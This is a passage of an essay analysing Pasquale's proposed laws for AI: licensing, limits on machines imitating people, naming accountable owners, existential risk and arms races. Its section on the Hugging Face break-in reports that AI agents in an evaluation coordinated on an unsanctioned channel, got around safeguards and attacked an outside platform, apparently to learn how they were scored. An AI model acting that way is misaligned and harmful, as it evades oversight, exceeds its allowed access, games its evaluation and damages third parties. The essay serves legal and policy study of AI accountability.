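The company with the voice software can therefore sell it in Europe for another year without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although the GDPR still applies. If the software infers emotions, it may already fall under the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for how companies should comply. According to the European Parliament briefing, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Under the Act, companies could go on selling without the new duties because the standards were late. Malgieri and Pasquale's presumption of unlawfulness would instead have kept high-risk products off the market until someone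 settled how to judge them. That would protect job applicants from bad software, but it could also keep a useful diagnostic tool from patients for years while the standards were being written.

### Licensing the data as well

The five tests first appeared in an essay Pasquale wrote alone for the Knight Institute in 2021. *Licensure as Data Governance* applied them to personal data. A large firm would need permission before it collected, analyzed or passed on information about people, so the voice-scoring company might need a license before it gathered any recordings.

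Pasquale wants to start so early because data collected for a good purpose often ends up serving a bad one. In the 2000s, American patients heard that large prescription databases would help emergency doctors avoid dangerous drug combinations. That use was not immediately profitable and did not spread. Private insurers instead used the databases to find people with existing illnesses and refuse them coverage. New inferences from data increase the danger. Pasquale cites an AI program that predicted with 75 percent accuracy who would develop Alzheimer's disease, using only writing samples.

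Pasquale thinks consent offers people little protection when firms collect their data, as with AI products. Google does not ask passersby before its camera cars photograph the street, and a borrower who needs a cheaper loan may let the lender read everything on her phone. He builds on a 2020 bill from Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio that would have barred firms from using personal data unless they could show that the use was strictly necessary for a permitted purpose. Pasquale suggests that a stricter version might require data brokers to get a government license.

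The prescription databases are Pasquale's best evidence, because a license limited to emergency care would have forbidden what the insurers did. The protection would have come from the limit on use, which a law could impose on insurers without requiring anyone to apply for permission to collect the data. Under such a law, though, the government would have to catch insurers after they had misused the data.

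### Objections to licensing

Critics of licensing say it protects established companies, which can afford the lawyers and audits. Malgieri and Pasquale reply that lighter duties for small firms would limit the damage to innovation. But they would not exempt small firms altogether, because a start-up whose software scores students can do as much harm as a large company. A small company selling voice-scoring software would still face costs that a large rival could spread over many more customers.

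They do not answer the related charge of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. They count some leading AI developers' support for licensing in its favor, although a skeptic would take it as a warning. They also suggest charging applicants fees to fund the regulator, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drug reviews. This would help an understaffed agency but make its budget depend on the firms it judges. Publishing the justifications would offer some protection, since outsiders could see what the regulator had accepted.

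On delay, Malgieri and Pasquale argue that advance approval makes the market more predictable for developers. But developers would still have to wait, and AI models may change several times in the meantime. Regular audits would catch some of the changes but give the regulator more work. Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU's AI Act still makes excessive demands on high-risk systems. If she is right, adding a public justification and a fairness test would make matters worse.

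Malgieri and Pasquale concede that the grounds for refusing a license need more work, and say that any licensing system involves difficult judgments. They also accept a criticism from Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who doubt that technical standards bodies can judge questions of civil rights. They would fund and strengthen these bodies until someone proposes better ones.

Vague criteria are a particular problem in the United States, where the First Amendment protects some uses of information as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, argue that the Constitution significantly limits the government's power over AI, including its power to license models. Pasquale compares a license to the permit a city requires for a parade, which protects public order without judging the marchers' message. He and Malgieri also cite an Illinois case in which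 Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed a constitutional right to gather and analyze its data. The court applied only intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding standard of review, because the state's biometric privacy law was content-neutral.

The comparison to parade permits works for the security test, which does not depend on the content of the data. It is much weaker for the appropriateness test, because American courts accept parade permits only when clear standards limit officials' discretion, and an official who decides which inferences an employer may draw has broad discretion. Credit law, which has long barred lenders from using race, religion or marital status in their scores, is a better precedent for Pasquale. A licensing law that also named the forbidden factors in advance would be safer in court.

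### Counterfeit money and simulated care

Pasquale's second law bars machines from passing for people or feigning feeling. In the interview with Joseph, he explained it by comparing programmers whose chatbots fool people to counterfeiters. Real money loses value once enough forged money is in circulation, and he expects human relationships to lose value in the same way if machines can freely imitate people's speech, appearance and emotions.

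The counterfeiting analogy fits fake accounts on social media well. Whoever accepts a single forged banknote loses money, but thousands of forgeries make shopkeepers suspicious of every customer. Similarly, when automated accounts with computer-generated faces flood a political hashtag, readers begin to doubt the real people who use it. Those people lose credibility even if they never deal with a bot, so individuals cannot solve the problem by being careful.

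The comparison to counterfeiting fits less well when a machine's maker is open about what it is. Play money is not counterfeit, because nobody tries to pass it off as real. Pasquale needs another argument against an openly artificial nurse, and he offers this one: "Care is only care if it can be abandoned". A human nurse who stays with a difficult patient could have left, while a robot only follows its program. He grants that a robot may soothe people. His argument is a good reason not to advertise a "caring robot", but a lonely patient may reasonably prefer simulated care to none.

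These two arguments lead to different laws. A duty to disclose allows a machine to imitate people as long as users know it is a machine, while a ban forbids the imitation even if they know. Pasquale told Joseph that he wanted to stop "only the fakery" and that people could still enjoy robot services and entertainment, which suggests a duty to disclose. But he also said that his book proposes bans on AI that counterfeits certain human qualities.

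### A toy, a teacher and a companion

Pasquale's example of an acceptable robot is Dragonbot, a plush dragon with a cell phone inside that lets it talk. A child can leave it in a closet for days or take out the phone without hurting anyone. As long as she understands that it is a toy, she is learning the difference between people and things. The toy passes under either kind of law, but it could fail if it told her that it had been lonely in the closet, because it would be feigning a feeling and a young child might believe it.

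Pasquale objects to humanoid teachers even when pupils are told that the teacher is a machine. Children learn to care about others partly by finding out that neglect hurts them, and their teachers and classmates have always been people with needs and fears of their own. This is a serious concern, but it has little to do with counterfeiting, since a plain metal box that taught the same lessons would also deprive the children of a human teacher. The first law, against replacing professionals, explains the objection better than the second.

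The hardest case is an adult who pays for a companion chatbot, knows it is software, and enjoys being told that it missed her. She already has full disclosure, so a law against deception would not protect her further. A ban on feigned feeling would take the chatbot away from her, even though she is no more deceived than someone who cries at a novel.

The better reason to worry about a chatbot's user is that she may come to depend on it, and the company can exploit that. Replika's users were distressed by changes to a companion that most of them presumably knew was artificial. Malgieri and Pasquale criticize the draft AI Act for not requiring chatbots to be assessed before release, even those that can affect users' emotions, and point to a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged. Licensing is an option between labeling chatbots and banning them. The developer would have to show that its chatbot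 did not manipulate vulnerable users before selling it to adults who wanted it.

### What the new chatbot laws require

Lawmakers have relied heavily on disclosure. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that this duty took effect in August 2026 without postponement. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours in a long one. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users known to be minors. Both states also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

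These laws address the first half of Pasquale's second law, passing for a person, but mostly do not address the second. Neither state's law stops a chatbot from telling an adult that it loves her once she has seen the notice. The AI Act goes somewhat further. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which apply even when users have been given a notice. But these bans depend on harm, while Pasquale objects to the imitation itself.

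The gap matters because so many people use these products knowingly. *Regulating AI Companions*, a survey of recent legal scholarship in The Regulatory Review, reports that nearly three in four American teenagers have used an AI companion and half use one regularly. In the scholarship it covers, Clare Huntington of Columbia Law School argues that the law should take account of how users experience these relationships, including the attachments that make them vulnerable. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem would let users sue over defective designs and missing warnings after the harm has occurred. The proposal closest to Pasquale's licensing scheme is from Carolyn Wheeler, writing as a law student at Texas A&M, who wants the FDA to regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices, with standards for both safety and effectiveness. A company would then need evidence that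 its chatbot helps users, in addition to disclosing that it is a machine.

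## Existential risk, arms races and the duty to name a responsible person

Regulators can only license, and plaintiffs can only sue, someone they can identify. Pasquale's fourth law therefore requires every AI system to identify its creator, controller and owner. The danger of anonymity is clearest with weapons. In the book excerpt, Pasquale warns that facial recognition databases combined with cheap micro-drones would amount to "an anonymous global assassination force".

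The law lists three roles because different people may fill them. One company may train a model, another may use it to build an agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision), and a customer may run the agent. *Acting with AI* (2026), an article on tort liability, describes personal agents that remember earlier sessions and send messages for their users. It also describes Moltbook, a social platform that claimed more than a million registered agent accounts. If one of these agents causes harm, a court may have to trace a long and partly hidden chain of causes. An injured person who had the three names would know where to start, though the court would still have to decide how to divide the blame.

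Some AI agents may have no traceable owner. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. It also reports that Argentina's President Milei proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison.

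Pasquale told Joseph in 2020 that a court could shut a machine off or take away its assets, and the machine might subtract a thousand points from the value of similar actions in future, but it would feel no regret or pain. Deterrence may not need regret, since a penalty that changes the machine's behavior serves part of its purpose. But the penalty does not compensate the victim unless someone with money is liable for what the machine does.

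### When a system changes after release

Pasquale accepts that some systems will drift from what their owners programmed as they interact with people and other machines. He would require the original creator to build in constraints that record what influenced the system and prevent bad outcomes. If someone else hacks or disables those constraints, that person becomes responsible for what the system does.

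This rule is clear but too generous to careless creators. If a teenager could remove the constraints in an afternoon, the company that built them should share the blame. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards. Under Pasquale's rule, responsibility would pass from a known company to a stranger who may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the creator should have foreseen the tampering.

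Pasquale also wants individuals inside a company to be accountable. In Brooklyn Law School's *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (2021), an interview by the philosopher Evan Selinger, he suggested that software engineers might need a license they could lose for taking part in an egregious scam, as doctors can lose theirs. Engineers could then refuse an unethical project, and their employer could not easily replace them, because any other engineer would risk the same penalty.

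### "Mind children" and the power to check a machine

Pasquale gave Joseph a stronger version of the fourth law. "In my vision of the future, we never get truly autonomous AI," he said, because every system must have people responsible for it "who can check any action it may take". He is proposing a limit on what people may build, not predicting what machines will be able to do. The rule requires a company both to name a responsible person, which it can do by filling in a register, and to have someone who can check every action, which it can do only if its engineers know how to build such a system. Read literally, the law forbids any AI that nobody can check, however clearly its maker has labeled it. A regulator could enforce this by requiring a license in advance.

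Pasquale expected resistance from some researchers who pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. They think of AIs as "mind children" that will be as competent and capable of free will as human children. The law does not punish parents for their children's crimes, so on this view it should not punish engineers for what their robots do. He replied that simulating human will or intelligence is very different from having it.

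His reply depends on a disputed claim about minds that he does not need. AI companies design their models' motives, run thousands of copies of them and sell their services, none of which parents do with their children. Even if the models had free will, that would not by itself relieve the companies of responsibility, since employers answer for much of what their employees do at work, although employees have wills of their own.

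### Pasquale's statements on existential risk

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Pasquale's criticism of people who warn about it is mostly implicit. His relevant statements date from 2020 and early 2021:

- **September 2020:** The launch slides for the book, by Pasquale, repeat a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which robots in a vast enclosed jungle evolve into ever better killing machines. When Domingos presented it at a Pentagon research workshop, an officer called it feasible. The slides also say that nuclear threats seem "far more severe" than killer robots.
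- **2020, in the book:** Pasquale calls the notion of "out of control" robots that escape their creator "nebulous". He adds that such accidents may be unavoidable, and that projects with no responsible party could be as dangerous as unregulated bioengineering of viruses.
- **2020, to Joseph:** Growing investment in killer robots can end only in "the chaos of slaughter" or in an order that machines maintain by intimidation. He also describes the hope that robots will eventually supplant people, and objects that it depends on what one counts as an improvement.
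- **January 2021, to Selinger:** His examples of permanent, irreversible losses are political, such as the Supreme Court's intervention in the 2000 election. Small changes in law, he says, could set the technology industry on a path toward arms races, exploitation and constant surveillance.

Pasquale does not estimate the chance of extinction in any of these statements, or answer the arguments of people who fear it. He made them all before ChatGPT was released, so he was not judging the AI agents of 2026. His articles on licensing and medical liability, published from 2022 to 2024, are about harms such as discrimination, manipulation and injury to patients.

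The comparison with viruses makes it hard to call Pasquale a skeptic. A virus can escape from a laboratory and kill people without any intentions, so he seems to object to the vagueness of the story about escaping robots, not to the idea that an uncontrolled system could do enormous damage. Unlike most writers on existential risk, though, he attributes catastrophe to governments and companies that build dangerous machines to gain on their rivals, even if the machines have no goals of their own.

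### The displacement argument and who makes it

Several of Pasquale's allies go further and argue that talk of existential risk does harm itself. Their case has four premises:

1. The public and politicians have limited attention.
2. Talk of runaway machines shifts blame from companies to the technology.
3. Companies gain from this shift.
4. The harms that AI already causes go unanswered as a result.

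Ethicists led by Nancy Jecker argue that predictions of distant disaster draw attention away from problems AI is causing now, according to *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release on their 2024 article. Pasquale's closest remark is about leading economists of automation. In a 2020 piece with Vaheesan, he said they were so absorbed in abstractions that they could not deal with the climate, COVID and inequality catastrophes "in front of their faces".

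AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, is the clearest ally on blame. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that extreme positions, both hopeful and fearful, undermine effective governance, though they say they take long-term risks seriously. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejecting the habit of treating AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. In Pasquale's 2021 interview, Selinger, not Pasquale, made a similar statement, that Wall Street and Silicon Valley use opaque algorithms to "deflect responsibility". Selinger was summarizing *The Black Box Society*, and the words concern secrecy, not talk of runaway machines.

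The premise about gain comes from *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group where Pasquale held a fellowship in 2020. It describes claims about AGI's transformative effects as central to companies' pitch to investors. Pasquale makes a similar point in his launch slides, where he calls the claim that machines can reproduce every task "a political argument to put AI researchers in charge" of fields such as health care and education. He was criticizing boasts about what AI could do, though, not warnings that it might kill people.

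Pasquale has documented many present harms, but he does not blame their neglect on fear of extinction. His allies make the full displacement argument.

### Replies to the displacement argument

Recent legislation is evidence against the premise that attention to extinction risk keeps legislators from addressing other harms. The EU's ban on social scoring took effect before its rules for general-purpose models, and New York and California enacted their chatbot laws when warnings about extinction were already common. Late technical standards explain the EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI systems better than fear of superintelligence does.

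The argument also doesn't show whether the danger is real. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Someone who accepted all four premises could conclude that governments should spend more on present harms, but would need separate evidence to conclude that they should spend less on preventing catastrophe.

It is also not obvious that companies gain from frightening people. In *Demystifying the AI Discourse*, Hu and Sobel (2026) quote the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, in which the company warned investors that its efforts to reduce catastrophic or existential risks might fail. Such a warning may make the product sound powerful, but it also gives regulators a reason to restrict the product and gives anyone who later sues evidence that the company knew of the danger.

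Hu and Sobel's version of the complaint is more persuasive because it does not depend on anyone being insincere. They argue that incalculable risks, incalculable benefits and constant demands for urgent action leave even well-informed readers confused and passive. The two professors include themselves among those readers and call the threats "assuredly serious". On their account, the main damage is this paralysis, which could delay action on extinction risk as much as action on credit scores.

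Another objection to Pasquale's remedy is that naming an owner does not make a system controllable. Kolt (2026) examines AI agents through the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more optimistic about the courts and thinks tort law needs only targeted refinements. The two views are compatible, because a court can decide who pays for an accident even if nobody could have prevented it. But compensation is useless against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue or to pay. The only part of the fourth law that can help with that risk is the requirement that someone be able to check the machine.

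### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

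California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). By then the break-in had become a standard case for lawyers. *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (Harvard Law Today, 2026) covered a forum on what the break-in meant for government.

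In the incident, hundreds of agents coordinated through a channel they were not supposed to have and attacked an outside company. This was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but far from the permanent loss that counts as an existential risk. Still, the idea of AI escaping its makers' control is no longer "nebulous."

The attack was also a failure of accountability, but the duty to identify the agents' creator, controller and owner would have added nothing, because OpenAI was all three. The fourth law also demanded a person able to check the agents' actions before they reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI had none. Built-in constraints served only one of the two functions Pasquale gives them. Enough of a record survived for METR to count the attackers and infer their motive, but nothing prevented the attack. His rule about hackers does not shift responsibility away from OpenAI, because the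 agents got around the safeguards themselves and no outsider had disabled them.

Ayres and Balkin identify another legal difficulty in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on what a person intended, but current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. If OpenAI did not intend the break-in and its agents could not intend it in the legal sense, there might be no culprit under a rule against deliberate hacking. California's allegation avoids this problem by relying on what OpenAI should have foreseen.

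The outcome of that case matters to both sides of the displacement debate. If ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents, the break-in was mainly a corporate failure, as Pasquale's allies would expect. If even the best available precautions would have failed, people who worry about uncontrollable AI were right about these systems. OpenAI would have broken Pasquale's fourth law either way, since the law forbids running a system that nobody can check. But in the second situation, he would have to agree with them that the systems were uncontrollable to apply it.

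The suit counts against the premise that talk of runaway machines shifts blame to the technology. Newspapers and law schools spoke freely of rogue AI, but the country's largest state still blamed the company within four months. OpenAI's phrase for the break-in, a "warning shot", fits the premise better, because it makes a company's failure sound like a signal from the machines. The break-in also undermines the contrast between present and speculative harms on which the displacement argument depends, because it was both a runaway-machine story and an injury to a real business.

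### Arms races with nothing to win

A developer that stops to check its agents may fall behind one that doesn't. Pasquale's third law, which opposes AI that intensifies zero-sum arms races, addresses this kind of pressure. One example he gave Joseph was high-frequency stock trading, where firms compete to place their orders first.

Suppose two traders split a fixed gain of 100. If neither spends anything on speed, each gets 50. If each spends 30 on faster computers, they still split the 100 equally and each is left with 20. They have spent 60 between them and neither trades any faster relative to the other. They do it anyway, because a trader who alone buys the faster computer can take the whole 100:

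| One trader's net gain | Rival spends nothing | Rival spends 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader spends nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Trader spends 30 | 70 | 20 |

Spending leaves the trader 20 better off whatever the rival does. Neither can safely stop alone, so they need an outside authority. A tax of slightly more than 20 on the faster computer would make spending the worse choice in both cases, and both traders would go back to 50. In practice the total is rarely so fixed. If faster trading made shares easier to buy and sell, for example, part of the 60 spent would have bought something useful, and a regulator would have to judge how much.

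Pasquale applies the same reasoning to borrowers. His launch slides describe Vina, who has too little credit history to get a loan. A new lender offers her good terms if she lets it copy everything on her phone and resell the data. She gets a car loan and repays it on time, but trade secrecy prevents her from finding out what happened to her data. The first borrowers to accept such an offer gain an advantage. Once most people accept, the advantage disappears, and anyone who refuses looks like a bad risk.

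Vina's case is less clearly zero-sum than the traders', since she got a car loan she could not have had otherwise. The law fits better where borrowers who already have good credit give up their privacy to compete for slightly lower rates. In both cases, a legislature can remove the advantage of offering lenders access to a phone by barring all lenders from reading it. The slides propose limits on the data lenders may use, a right to have data erased and a ban on basing credit on certain behavior. One of their examples is a report that lenders in India turn down people who are politically active on Twitter.

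Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are harder to regulate because no legislature governs the competitors. Campaigners want a treaty to ban them, like the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers. In his slides, Pasquale argues that this approach is too narrow, because it leaves out nuclear weapons, and too broad, because some autonomous defenses against cyberattack seem necessary. He also rejects the view that endless arms races are realistic, because accepting them would leave weaker countries with nothing but domination by the strongest.

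Pasquale instead proposes making such weapons rarer and more expensive through taxes on defense contractors, greater liability for accidents and smaller military budgets in the countries that spend most. He is encouraged by the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that the American defense budget under Eisenhower acted as a self-imposed restraint on the Western arms buildup. But no authority can impose a tax on all states, and a government that taxes its own contractors while its rival does not puts itself at a disadvantage. Pasquale also wants countries that now spend little on defense to spend more, so that no power dominates. This might produce a better balance, but it could also bring more countries into the arms race.

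Military budgets may be the wrong target. The defense analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US Defense Department's budget, and he disputes that the United States and China are in a spending race, calling it an "adoption competition" instead. Cutting budgets would do little to slow a contest over how quickly each side puts AI to use. Competitive pressure might also force militaries to hand control to machines, a risk raised in the same discussion, and that would remove the person whom the fourth law requires. A treaty could require a human to approve every strike, but a drone that waits for approval looks the same from the outside as one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.
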